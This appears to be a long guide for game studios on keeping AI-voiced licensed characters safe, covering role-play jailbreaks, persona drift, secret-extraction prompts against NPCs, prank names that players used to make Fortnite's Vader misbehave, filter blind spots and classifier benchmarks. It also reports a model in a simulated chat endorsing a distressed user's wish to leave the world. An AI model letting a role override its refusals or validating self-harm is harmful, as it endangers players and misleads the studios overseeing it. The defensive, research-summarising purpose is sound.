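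Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayals of villains, and some of their results fit that explanation. Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the heaviest penalties among the villains' negative traits. The Claude models, which the paper describes as strongly safety-aligned, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 as villains despite ranking near the top as general chatbots. But Qwen3-Max came last, and DeepSeek-V3 also ranked below every Claude model. Villains labeled "loyal" drew an average penalty of 3.74, against 3.33 for cruel ones, and no supplier trains a model to avoid loyalty. There were only 23 loyal villains, but the result suggests that some of these characters are hard to write for other reasons. Yi and colleagues didn't compare one model before and after safety training, which would have tested their explanation directly.

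Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the villains' scores, though it might be expected to help with scheming. Across seven models that can answer with or without it, villains averaged 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

None of the models is newer than 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to which one a studio should choose now. Newer models may play villains better, and a studio should compare them on its own scenes.

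### Whether a role weakens refusals

There is clearer evidence of the opposite failure, in which playing a role leads a model to give harmful answers. *The Assistant Axis* tested three open models on 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question, taken from an existing set of jailbreaks. One role was an eco-extremist who promotes violence. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when given only the question, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when the role was added. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

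Those roles were designed to produce harmful answers, so the figures don't describe an ordinary game character. A second experiment covered 275 roles, from consultants to demons. The model answered an innocent question in its role and then received a harmful one, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The researchers compared the model's activations (its internal state) during the first answer with those of the ordinary assistant. The further apart the activations were, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

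A correlation of that size means distance from the assistant accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character's nature matters too, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. By that reasoning, the harbourmaster is a greater risk than Brine, even if both are equally theatrical.

Training a model to play roles can also weaken its refusals. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model on 95 roles from RoleBench, a collection of character dialogue. The model's average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but its refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The paper proposes a training method, SaRFT, that adapts its safety controls to each role.

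*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that suggests one way learning to talk like a character can make a model less likely to refuse. Qi and colleagues trained a model on harmless requests, with each answer first announcing that the speaker was "AOA, your absolutely obedient agent". The model then complied with harmful requests too. Character dialogue could teach a similar habit if the character always answers whatever anyone asks. *Picky LLMs* also reports risks from a milder practice, which assigns the model a job such as medical professional in the training questions but leaves the answers unchanged.

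Refusals need not become weaker, as the sarcastic refusal in Maiya and colleagues' study showed. A studio that fine-tunes Brine could include similar refusals in his voice among the training examples.

The researchers behind *The Assistant Axis* tried a remedy that acts while the model writes. They call it activation capping. Ordinary steering pushes the activations all the time, but capping does nothing until they stray too far from the assistant:

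h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activations, *v* is the direction toward the assistant (scaled to length one), ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far *h* points in that direction, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 2 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 0.5, the software adds 1.5 times *v* to *h*. If ⟨h, v⟩ is above 2, the software leaves *h* unchanged.

Capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. In one conversation, Qwen still played an insider-trading information broker but suggested lawful alternatives or refused. None of the four tests measured how well the model played a character, though. Pirates were among the roles least like the default assistant in Qwen, and ghosts were at the far end of the scale in Llama. A cap might therefore make Brine, a ghost pirate, safer by making him sound like an assistant.

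These refusal experiments are also out of date. *The Assistant Axis* tested only Gemma 2, Qwen 3 (with reasoning switched off) and Llama 3.3, and acknowledges that none was a frontier model. Current commercial models may resist role-based jailbreaks much better, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### When a character should step out of the story

Epic Games tells creators that if a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, its characters direct the player to professional help. Licensors are unlikely to object to that break in character.

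*The Assistant Axis* includes simulated conversations in which two models drifted into the role of a devoted companion, a role some game characters are supposed to play from the first line. Llama 3.3, with no character to play, talked to a user in emotional distress. It began cautiously, then claimed a special bond with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Qwen promised to be with a lonely user forever and missed a possible reference to suicide. With activation capping, both models encouraged the user to seek contact with other people.

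Recognising a crisis is difficult because players talk about dying all the time. In its October rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy rope. The model should respond to the distress and not recommend a hardware store. A player who asks Brine for rope probably wants to tie up a boat, and the request becomes alarming only alongside remarks like those about the job and the rent. A filter that reads one message at a time could miss the connection.

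Some players will also fake a crisis to record a clip, much as one told a character in Where Winds Meet that their child had died. The character should still respond seriously, because missing a real crisis could lead to someone's death, while taking a fake one seriously spoils a joke.

Brine's usual instructions would be dangerous here. His prompt tells him to mistake anything unfamiliar for something at sea and, if someone is rude, to go back to talking about the hat. The prompt therefore needs an explicit exception. In that case, he could drop the boasting, say plainly that he isn't joking, and urge the player to talk to a trusted adult or a crisis line. If the voice is a replica of a dead actor's, the licensor and the family will probably want to approve those lines before launch.

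The model can usually refuse a harmful request without breaking character. If a player asks a harbourmaster character how to blackmail a classmate, she can protect the classmate by saying that she doesn't give lessons to amateurs and changing the subject. But a player in danger may mistake an in-character refusal for part of the story, so the model should break character whenever the player needs to understand that the answer is serious. Examples include a physical emergency and a child sincerely asking whether the character is real.

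### What the suppliers' rules allow a persona to do

The company that supplies the model also has rules about when a character may lie, swear or frighten people. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Developers direct their own applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

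The October 2025 version sets out that ranking in detail. These are some of its rules that bear on a game character:

| Level | Who or what can override the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No slurs or demeaning content aimed at protected groups; no encouragement of self-harm; no sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts, such as art |
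| User | A developer or user who says so explicitly | No gratuitous abuse or harassment |
| Guideline | The context alone | No swearing |

A developer has a lot of freedom under these rules. The harbourmaster may threaten the player's boat, and Brine may insult the player's sailing if the studio asks for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The studio behind a family-film pirate therefore needs to forbid swearing explicitly, as Brine's prompt does. OpenAI has since retired much of its style guidance, which is another reason not to rely on a default.

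OpenAI's ban on slurs has an exception for factual discussion in an educational context. If players did get Vader to say a slur by asking about regional slang, a neutral answer from an ordinary assistant might have been acceptable under such a rule, but the slur caused a scandal coming from Vader. OpenAI's rules never applied to him because he ran on a Google model, but the example shows how a reply can comply with a model supplier's rules and still appal a licensor.

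In August 2026, OpenAI clarified its principles on relational interactions with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), which could affect companion characters that befriend or flirt with players. The October version adds a rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even in an apparent simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. A developer who lets the harbourmaster sink ships should probably state in the prompt that the ships are part of a game.

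Models don't always follow their supplier's published rules, so a studio can't assume that a rule will hold because it has been written down. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of its tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests cover the whole Spec, including tone and personality, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate doesn't measure how often it gives dangerous replies.

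*Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, though the constitution does include some firm rules. One, quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, requires Claude to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing an AI persona with another name. The rule implies that Claude may play such a persona.

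The word "sincerely" allows for fiction. A player who calls Brine a chatbot in a hat is teasing him, and he can answer as a pirate. A nine-year-old who asks whether he gets lonely when the console is off may really want to know. If Brine ran on Claude, he could not tell that child that no computer was involved. The two players might use almost the same words, and a transcript would not include the child's tone of voice. A prompt that tells the character never to break character "under any circumstances" would conflict with this rule and OpenAI's rule on self-harm.

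Neither company's rules cover Brine's opinion of the third film, so the licensor and the studio have to write their own rules for off-brand replies.

### The assistant as a learned role

Many researchers would object that the assistant, described so far as the thing underneath the character, is also a role. A model first learns to continue any kind of text, so it can produce lines for any speaker. Its developer later trains it to write the lines of one speaker, a helpful AI. OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly described a model designed to "play one participant, called the assistant". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec calls the model GPT instead.

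*The Assistant Axis* is the main evidence for this view. The researchers had each of the three models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, using five prompts for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The researchers also measured the ordinary assistant's position, which was almost at the consultants' end.

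The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations as the assistant and its average activations across the roles. Pushing a model away from the assistant along this axis made it more likely to take its role literally. When Qwen was prompted to act as a software debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was a language model. After a moderate push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. A stronger push produced mystical, theatrical prose.

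The researchers also applied the axis to versions of Gemma and Llama not yet trained as assistants. When these models completed the phrase "My job is to", steering them toward the assistant made their completions describe therapists and consultants more often. The assistant thus seems to draw on kinds of helpful people that the model had already learned about from ordinary text.

One objection is that the researchers built the axis by subtracting everything else from the assistant, so it was bound to separate the two. This objection is largely resolved because the map of roles showed the same pattern before they placed the assistant on it. The map wasn't completely independent of the assistant, since some of the averages came from replies in which the model still identified itself as an AI.

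On ordinary assistant conversations, the role directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The researchers suspect that the rest reflects content and grammar, and they concede that a single straight line probably oversimplifies the assistant.

A deeper objection is that the assistant does not behave like other roles. In the studies of long conversations, models playing fictional characters gradually returned to being the assistant. After Qwen had played the insider-trading broker and the user had asked enough ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. If the assistant is a role, developers have trained it so heavily that the model tends to return to it.

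Some limits also seem to hold across roles. A model can refuse to help with steroids while keeping a sarcastic voice, which should be rare if refusals belonged only to the assistant persona. The evidence fits the view that training attaches refusals most firmly to the assistant and less firmly to characters unlike it. This would explain why a convincing villain is hard to keep safe. The prompt that makes the harbourmaster believable also moves the model away from the assistant persona, where its refusals are most reliable.

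### Which findings apply outside games

Companies also assign models roles as tutors, receptionists and sales staff. Several weaknesses of game characters should appear in these roles too, because they come from how a model processes its prompt. A customer service persona that can't see a caller's records may believe the caller's invented story of a colleague's promise as readily as Zhao Dali in Where Winds Meet believed a made-up pregnancy. A receptionist with a confidential note in its prompt has the problem Zhang measured in characters that were not supposed to know a secret. Persona drift has already appeared outside games, in the simulated student with ADHD.

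The user's latest message also matters in any role. In *The Assistant Axis*, the content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell between the assistant and other roles, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Within those conversations, what the user had just said seemed to matter more than where the model had been before. A single well-chosen message may therefore move a model out of a tutor role as quickly as out of a pirate role.

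The findings about villains depend on a fictional setting. A bank has no use for a persona that lies and threatens, so it doesn't need a model that can do both convincingly while refusing to help with real fraud. A bank's assistant can also judge sincerity more easily, because there is no story in which a caller's statement about wanting to die might be dialogue.

The problems with voice apply only to roles that speak. A model working as a telephone receptionist could also read out a name that looks harmless but sounds obscene, which could embarrass the performer if the voice is licensed.

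How often a role fails depends most on its audience. Vader's fame probably attracted many attacks on his first morning in Fortnite, and the players who made him misbehave announced it within hours. An accounting assistant offers pranksters little, so attacks on it may be rare even if the same trick would work on both. But people who attack a business persona may want money or private data, and they have no reason to post a clip when they succeed. If the assistant approves a false refund, the company may not find out until somebody checks the accounts.

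## Filters and restricted replies around the model

A studio that can't rely on its model to refuse in character can check the conversation with separate software, a guardrail that still works after the persona has failed. If a player gets Captain Brine to say something vile, a filter can stop the line before the voice model reads it aloud. A full set of checks screens the player's words, applies the model supplier's own settings, and then screens the text of the reply and how it will sound.

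### Checking what the player says

An input classifier is a program, often a small language model, that estimates how likely a player's message is to be abusive or an attempt to override the developer's instructions. If the estimate passes a threshold, the game can reject the message before the character's model replies. Google, whose model wrote Vader's lines, now offers developers an adjustable "jailbreak" filter of this kind (*Safety settings*).

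Such a filter can only catch messages that look like attacks, and many attacks sound like ordinary play. In *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the part of a medieval nobleman with ties to a secret society. They told it never to reveal those ties, sent it 30 messages meant to draw the secret out, and counted three replies as leaks. One of the successful messages did little more than ask the nobleman to trust the speaker and be honest. Anybody might question a suspect that way, so a filter strict enough to block that message would also block much of the game.

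Insults are hard to filter for the same reason. Much of the fun of Brine is being rude to him and hearing his reply. Ubisoft, the publisher of the Assassin's Creed games, says that the characters in its NEO NPC prototype have "a lot of filters" for toxic input, and that its team distinguishes between antagonising a character and being insulting. The distinction is sensible, but this is Ubisoft's description of its own product, not a measurement. Ubisoft is more candid about ToxBuster, its tool for moderating chat between players, and says that keeping up with the slang, abbreviations and coded language people use to get past preventive measures is a major challenge.

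In a voice game, the transcript may also reach the filter too late. When a model takes in audio directly, a separate speech recognition program produces the transcript. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, this transcript can arrive after the model has started to reply. OpenAI also tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide", because the recognition program and the voice model may interpret the same sounds differently. The program could therefore transcribe a mumbled question as an innocent one while the model answers a ruder one. A developer can hold back the reply until a check has finished, but transcription and checking then add to the player's wait.

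A filter can fail completely when content reaches the model in a form the filter can't process. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text classifiers on requests delivered as images. The classifiers blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones, because no text had reached them. On typed requests, the same classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless normally. A studio could make the equivalent mistake by attaching a text filter to a game whose model receives only sound, and a test with typed messages wouldn't reveal it.

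### The supplier's safety settings

Google's adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, they are off by default because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses. Only a few protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on. A studio that assumes its supplier is filtering hate speech may therefore have no filter for it. Vader ran on an older model, and the press reports don't give his filter settings.

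Google gives video game dialogue as an example of where a developer may want to allow more content that Google's filter rates as dangerous. The developer sets a threshold for each category, but the threshold applies to the probability that content is unsafe, not to its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," although many people would find the second more severe. The difference matters to a licensor because a threat to punch someone is in character for a pirate, while a line with even a small chance of being a racial slur may not be worth the risk.

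Google's cloud service for businesses also scores severity and uses both scores by default, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Google doesn't update these filters for a model it has already released, but a studio that switches to a newer model may get different filters without asking for them.

The filters that a developer can't adjust sometimes make mistakes too. A developer called rhystic1 was building a story generator based on the game Goddess of Victory: NIKKE, one of whose main characters is called Rapi. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's forum, rhystic1 reported that most prompts with her name were blocked as prohibited content, and that the same prompt worked without it. The developer guessed that the name was too similar to some unsafe word. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the fault, and the prompt later worked, so the cause remains uncertain. A studio with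 a licensed character can't rename her to suit a filter, so it would have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

Off-brand replies fall outside all of Google's categories, so stopping them takes a filter built for the character.

### Checking a reply as the character speaks

An output classifier reads the character's reply, so it can catch a bad line however the player obtained it. The hard part is deciding when to run it. A filter that needs the complete reply delays all the speech, unless the system delivers the reply immediately and withdraws it if the filter objects. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that this second approach exposes people to the harm first. A text chat can at least remove the message from the screen, but speech can't be withdrawn once it has been heard, and another player may be recording it.

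Voice systems therefore often check replies in pieces. OpenAI's software for voice agents runs a developer's checks on the transcript of the model's speech, by default every 100 characters (about seven seconds at a normal speaking pace) and again at the end. The model usually produces the transcript faster than the voice speaks it, so the software can often cut off the speech before anyone hears the bad part.

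Game characters tend to speak in short lines, though. Epic Games gives a ten-word limit as an example of a persona instruction. A line such as "In a hat? Madam, if I were in a hat, you would be swabbing my deck already" has about 75 characters, so with the default setting the software would check it only once, after the transcript was complete. The player might have heard the first words by then. A developer can shorten the interval, but the software then has to run more checks.

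A safer design holds each sentence back until a classifier has passed it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for this purpose. While the character speaks the first sentence, the model writes the second and the classifier checks it. As an illustration, suppose the model takes 0.4 seconds to write a 12-word sentence, the classifier takes 0.1 seconds to check it, and Brine takes about five seconds to say it. He starts speaking 0.1 seconds later than he would without a filter. The next sentence is ready well before he finishes, so only the first check need add a noticeable delay.

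That schedule depends on both programs answering promptly. In November 2025, Ubisoft demonstrated Teammates, an experimental shooter in which players talk to an AI assistant and two squad members. GamesBeat's *Ubisoft’s ‘Teammates’ demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025) reported that the characters sometimes took a couple of seconds to reply, which an attendee blamed on heavy traffic on Google's servers after a new model came out. A filter on a rented service can slow down in the same way, so the studio has to decide in advance whether a character speaks if the filter is late. For a licensed character, a short scripted line is the safer choice. Four of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed use scripted behavior when the model is late.

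Even with faster software, checking by sentence means the player can hear part of a reply before the classifier stops the rest. If Brine says, "You wish to look fine for your voyage? Then live on water for a week," the first sentence is harmless and the second is dangerous only because of what came before. SentGuard accounts for that context by reading the player's message and the whole reply so far at each check. But the player has already heard Brine's question, so the game needs some way to finish the exchange.

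Yu, Wang and colleagues compared their classifier with others on five collections of conversations, and the table gives their results for two of them. A harmful reply counts as caught if the classifier flagged it within the first two sentences, and a safe reply counts as a false alarm if the classifier flagged it at any point.

| Classifier | BeaverTails: caught | BeaverTails: false alarms | WildGuardTest: caught | WildGuardTest: false alarms |
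|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.7% | 13.4% | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 24.6% | 39.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.4% | 6.4% | 41.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 76.6% | 10.8% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| WildGuard | 82.5% | 23.8% | 71.5% | 11.0% |
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 7.9% | 88.7% | 4.5% |

SentGuard did best at early detection, but it was the only one trained for exactly this task. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are general models that were given only instructions. The differences between the two collections are more useful to a studio than the ranking. GPT-5.5 caught about twice as many harmful replies in one as in the other, so a supplier's single accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well a classifier will work on a pirate character's dialogue.

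A filter can also stop a reply before it turns harmful. For *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) had a model complete each of a set of unfinished replies in many ways, then trained a classifier, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the completions would be. On partial replies, StreamGuard had an F1 score of 81.9 out of 100, against 80.4 for a strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The gain is small, and prediction has a drawback for theatrical characters, whose harmless lines can start like threats. If Brine were to say "I will have your head measured for a proper hat," the classifier might stop him at "head."

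### False alarms on villains, and missed risks to children

A filter's definition of a threat can affect how many of a villain's lines it flags. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes software that labeled speech in clips, mostly from films, web videos and news. The software's first definition of a threat included giving orders, and it marked 715 lines as threats, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When the researchers limited the definition to threats of violence, the number fell by about 82%, to 129.

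Darth Vader gives orders constantly, so the broad definition would flag much of what he is supposed to say. The narrow one would still flag his threats of violence and would miss the harbourmaster's veiled remark about the boat inspection. A studio therefore has to write its own definition. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image filters, uses a policy with separate categories for real and fictional graphic violence and an exemption for combat sports, so an operator could block one category and allow another. Fiction is harder to separate from reality in dialogue. For example, "I know where you sleep" works as a threat to a character in the story but would alarm a child who has just described her bedroom.

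Error counts also depend on how the test collections label prompts. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined prompts that its classifier had flagged but a test collection had labeled safe. A notable portion involved covert poisoning, planned theft, lethal methods or soliciting violence, and the paper argued that flagging them was reasonable. That is probably true for an ordinary assistant, but in a pirate game, poisoning the governor and stealing his ship might be the next quest. The published rates may therefore overstate false alarms for an assistant and understate them for a character who plays a villain.

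Filters can also miss risks that matter especially for children. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing classifiers on conversations between young people and AI systems. Some were real chats shared by 15 volunteers aged 13 to 21, and others were written by a language model. The risks included emotional over-reliance, grooming and confusion about identity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.73 for Aegis. Most of these tools were built to find toxic language and similar overt harms, which explains some of the low scores. A companion character who tells a lonely 14-year-old that nobody else understands her may use no words that a general filter would flag. The paper's own classifier reached 0.88 after training on the same kind of conversations.

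### Word lists and the sound of a line

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words, and the software blocks any reply that contains one. The check takes almost no time, and anyone at the studio or the licensor can read the list and predict what it will block.

Demonstration code in OpenAI's documentation stops a voice agent from mentioning "Dom" by searching the text for those three letters. The same code would stop Brine from naming the Caribbean island of Dominica, and would let "dom" through in lower case. Matching whole words and ignoring capitals fixes both problems. Adjusting the matching doesn't help with a word that isn't on the list, or with an insult made entirely of ordinary words.

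Lists are more useful for specific names. All three replies that Shiomi and colleagues counted as leaks contained the secret society's name, so a list with one entry would have caught them, though it would have missed a reply that described the society without naming it. A licensor could also use a list to keep a character from naming competing films or the game's paid currency.

Word lists also miss prank names such as "Dixie Normus", which players got Vader to repeat, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite players are abusing AI Darth Vader*. Neither word would be on a list, but spoken together they sound like a crude sexual joke. An output classifier that checks text can also miss the name, unless its training data happened to include it with an explanation. The voice model may also pronounce a deliberately misspelled slur exactly like the slur.

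A filter could compare sounds instead of letters. It would convert each line into phonemes (the units of sound in a language), remove the gaps between words and search the result for forbidden sequences. The prank name Ivana Tinkle, for example, sounds roughly like "ee-vah-na-tin-kul", while "I wanna tinkle" sounds like "eye-wanna-tin-kul", so the filter has to accept near matches. Looser matching blocks more innocent phrases, and the right setting depends on the voice's accent.

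A studio could instead run speech recognition on the synthetic audio before playing it to the player. This catches respelled slurs, because the recogniser transcribes the spoken word, whatever the original spelling. It may not catch a prank name, since recognisers favour familiar words and could transcribe the name in its innocent form. The studio also has to generate some audio before it can check anything. A third option is a classifier that takes in audio directly. In the study of requests sent as images, a classifier that could process images distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well in images as in text, but sound may be harder. SentGuard, GLiGuard and YouthSafe were all tested on text.

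The simplest protection may be to have the character never repeat a name or phrase the player supplies. Brine can call everybody "sailor". Players would lose the pleasure of hearing a famous voice say their own names, but prank names would no longer work. This rule would also have prevented Vader from quoting Loserfruit's swearing. A prompt can only make such repetition less likely, so the game would also need to compare each reply with the player's recent words and block any that match too closely.

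### What the player hears instead

When a filter blocks a reply, the character still needs something to say. Google's service returns an error and none of the blocked text, so the studio has to supply a line.

Epic's tool for creators replaces blocked replies with a stock line, "I am not here to talk about these things". A creator, Wert, in *[persona] Can't prevent AI from NOT addressing the player*, reported telling a character not to address the player, but the character called the player "unknown user", which set off Epic's moderation. The false alarm appeared in the game but not in the editor where creators test their prompts. Epic's staff saw similar results and answered that the current rules seemed to steer characters toward addressing players by their outfits too often, so rules meant to improve the characters had apparently helped produce the text that moderation blocked.

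That stock line doesn't sound like Brine. He could deflect the question in his own voice with "My ears are full of seawater. Ask me about my hat." A studio can write and record a few dozen such lines in advance, have the licensor approve them, and play them without waiting for the model. It needs more than one because a player who hears the same sentence after every risky question learns what the filter blocks and can look for wording that passes.

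The character's line should also depend on which filter fired. A joke about seawater is a good answer to a request for a slur but would be cruel to a player who has mentioned suicide, so the filters must always separate messages about self-harm from ordinary rudeness.

The game then has to remove the blocked exchange from the conversation history, or the model may continue from it in the next reply. On Google's cloud service, the filter deletes the blocked text but gives the model no feedback, so if the game sends the player's provocation again as part of the history, the same bad reply may be just as likely the second time. OpenAI's software lets a developer remove or correct earlier items in the history. A careful studio would delete the provocation and insert the replacement line as Brine's reply, so that the model continues from the approved text.

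### How much two filters let through

Studios often run several filters, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Some invented figures show how much this depends on whether the filters make the same mistakes. Suppose a game's characters give 50 million replies a day and one reply in 10,000 is bad:

50,000,000 × 0.0001 = 5,000 bad replies

The studio has two filters, and each of them alone misses 5% of bad replies. The first lets through

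5,000 × 0.05 = 250

If the second filter's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 5% of these too:

250 × 0.05 = 12.5

That leaves about 12 bad replies a day. But the 250 replies are not a random selection. They have already got past one filter, and what made them difficult may make them difficult for any filter. Some will contain new slang, and others will be insults that depend on something the player said ten minutes earlier. If the second filter misses half of them, the result is

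250 × 0.5 = 125

This is ten times as many, although each filter still misses only 5% when tested on its own. Two classifiers trained on similar data are probably closer to the second case than the first. A studio can check this by testing the second filter on replies that the first missed, which is a much harder test than a fresh sample.

If 50 of the 5,000 bad replies are sound-alikes, offensive only when spoken, all 50 will get past filters that check only the text, no matter how many there are. A studio gains more from combining filters that work in different ways, such as a classifier and a check on sound, than from adding more of the same kind.

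Each added filter also blocks good replies. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless replies, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1.99%, or almost a million replies a day. At SentGuard's average false-alarm rate across five tests, 7.41%, a single filter would interrupt about 3.7 million harmless replies a day while screening for 5,000 bad ones. Most game chat is probably easier to judge than the test conversations. But *0%, 45%, or 99%* found that false alarms became much more common when harmless requests resembled harmful ones, and a villain's normal conversation is full of harmless lines that sound harmful.

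A studio needs records to know its real figures. The law firm Fenwick lists logging, alongside filters and topic limits, as both a design tool and a way to control legal risk. But logging conflicts with the privacy that parents expect for their children. A studio can count how often each filter fires without keeping anyone's words, but those counts leave out whatever the filters missed. Epic receives text logs with players' reports and uses them to improve its safeguards. These logs would be a good source of replies that got past the filters, although players who find Vader's replies funny have little reason to report him.

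### Giving the model less freedom

A filter has to recognise a bad reply among millions of good ones. A studio can avoid much of that problem by limiting what the character can say.

BPST, the system that writes emotional variants of each line before launch, is the strictest example that Mian and colleagues describe. The algorithm that chooses among the variants during play, a pursuit learning automaton, uses feedback from the conversation. In the standard version of this algorithm, each variant has a probability, and the software repeatedly raises the probability of the variant that has worked best so far and lowers the rest:

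best variant: p′ = p + λ(1 − p)

other variants: p′ = p − λp

If three variants each start with a probability of one third and the learning rate λ is 0.1, one update raises the best variant to 0.40 and lowers the other two to 0.30. A player who enjoys being insulted will gradually hear more of the insulting variants. Selection takes less than a second.

Reviewers can read and listen to every line before release, so players cannot insert a prank name into the dialogue. A performer or an estate could approve the recordings themselves. Reviewing a small part is manageable. If Brine has lines for 200 situations in five tones each, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of the 1,000 lines needs less than six hours.

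An approved line can still cause trouble when it answers the wrong question. If a game lets the player speak freely and then picks the closest stored answer, somebody will ask Brine whether he hates a particular group of people and try to get "With all my heart, sailor" in reply. Reviewers would have to read each line as the answer to the worst question they can think of. The bigger drawback is that Brine could mistake a phone battery for a row of cannons only if a writer had thought of it first. Players came to Vader to say things nobody had planned for, and with only stored answers he would not have made his remark about skibidi toilets and the Rebel Alliance.

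A fixed output format restricts a character's actions more than its speech. The model fills in a form with fields such as a mood, a decision and a line of dialogue, and the game reads the fields. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a player who must both reach a milestone and convince a character before the city gates open. Software can enforce the format by blocking, at each step of generation, any token that would break it. The decision about the gates can then only be "open" or "closed", so a player can't talk the character into an action that isn't on the form.

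The form does not ensure that the decision is correct, though. A player who deceives the character still gets a valid "open", so the game's own code should check whether the player has reached the milestone. The form also doesn't restrict the dialogue field, so Brine can still say anything there. But this restriction is worth having in almost any game where characters control something, because the fields take nothing away from the player's conversation. Some voice systems don't support it. OpenAI's Python software for real-time voice agents, for example, lets developers use tools but not structured output.

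Topic limits restrict a character further. A studio can list forbidden subjects, as Epic Games reportedly did for Vader, or list permitted ones and deflect everything else. A list of permitted subjects is much safer because the studio doesn't have to foresee every bad topic, but a pirate who changes the subject whenever someone mentions the modern world is dull. A studio can also limit language. Epic lets the characters in its creator tool respond only in English, which reduces the number of slurs its filters must recognise but shuts out players who speak other languages.

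In Ubisoft's (2025) account of Teammates, narrative director Virginie Mosser describes writing "fences" that let characters improvise within the lore and motivations she has given them. According to Wccftech, Ubisoft also says its software has guardrails against invented facts, bias and toxicity. These safeguards failed at least once during a demonstration on a trip that Ubisoft paid for. When GamesBeat asked the assistant Jaspar how to heal, he gave directions to health packs that did not exist in the game. A topic limit would not have blocked this answer, because health was a permitted topic.

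Jaspar relies entirely on a language model. The two squad members, Sofia and Pablo, combine one with traditional action trees, which handle shooting, taking cover and following the player. GamesBeat's reporter found that they still seemed much like human teammates and never heard a line repeated in over an hour. A licensed character could divide its dialogue similarly, with free conversation about the harbour and recorded lines for money, religion, sex and self-harm. The game would need a classifier to sort players' questions, and players would look for ones it sorts wrongly.

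Leaving a secret out of the prompt, which worked completely in Zhang's tests, usually restricts the character least. A filter that blocks the hat thief's name would also have to catch her initials, her job and every hint about her smile. If the secret isn't in his prompt, Brine can accuse anyone in town without giving it away, because he is guessing too.

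## Testing a character before release

Prompts, training and filters each fail some of the time, so a studio has to measure how often the combination fails. Testers need the finished character, with its filters and its voice. If they tested the model alone, they would miss a filter that blocks half of Captain Brine's jokes, or a name that sounds obscene only when he speaks it.

Brine needs several kinds of test. A harm test checks whether he encourages a player to starve herself, and a brand test checks whether he insults the third film. Other tests check whether he follows his character sheet, for instance by not reading signposts, and whether he remembers the story and stops complaining about his hat once the player has returned it. Each test has to cover both long and short conversations, and both hostile and friendly players.

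Ordinary game testing relies on the same steps producing the same result. If a door won't open, a tester writes down the steps and a programmer repeats them. Brine might fail once in 200 attempts at the same question, so the tester has to ask the question many times and record the failure rate. Mian and colleagues conclude that standard quality assurance doesn't work on output that changes every time. They add that none of the papers they reviewed covers what happens when a supplier updates or retires the model.

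### A difficult player who stays in the story

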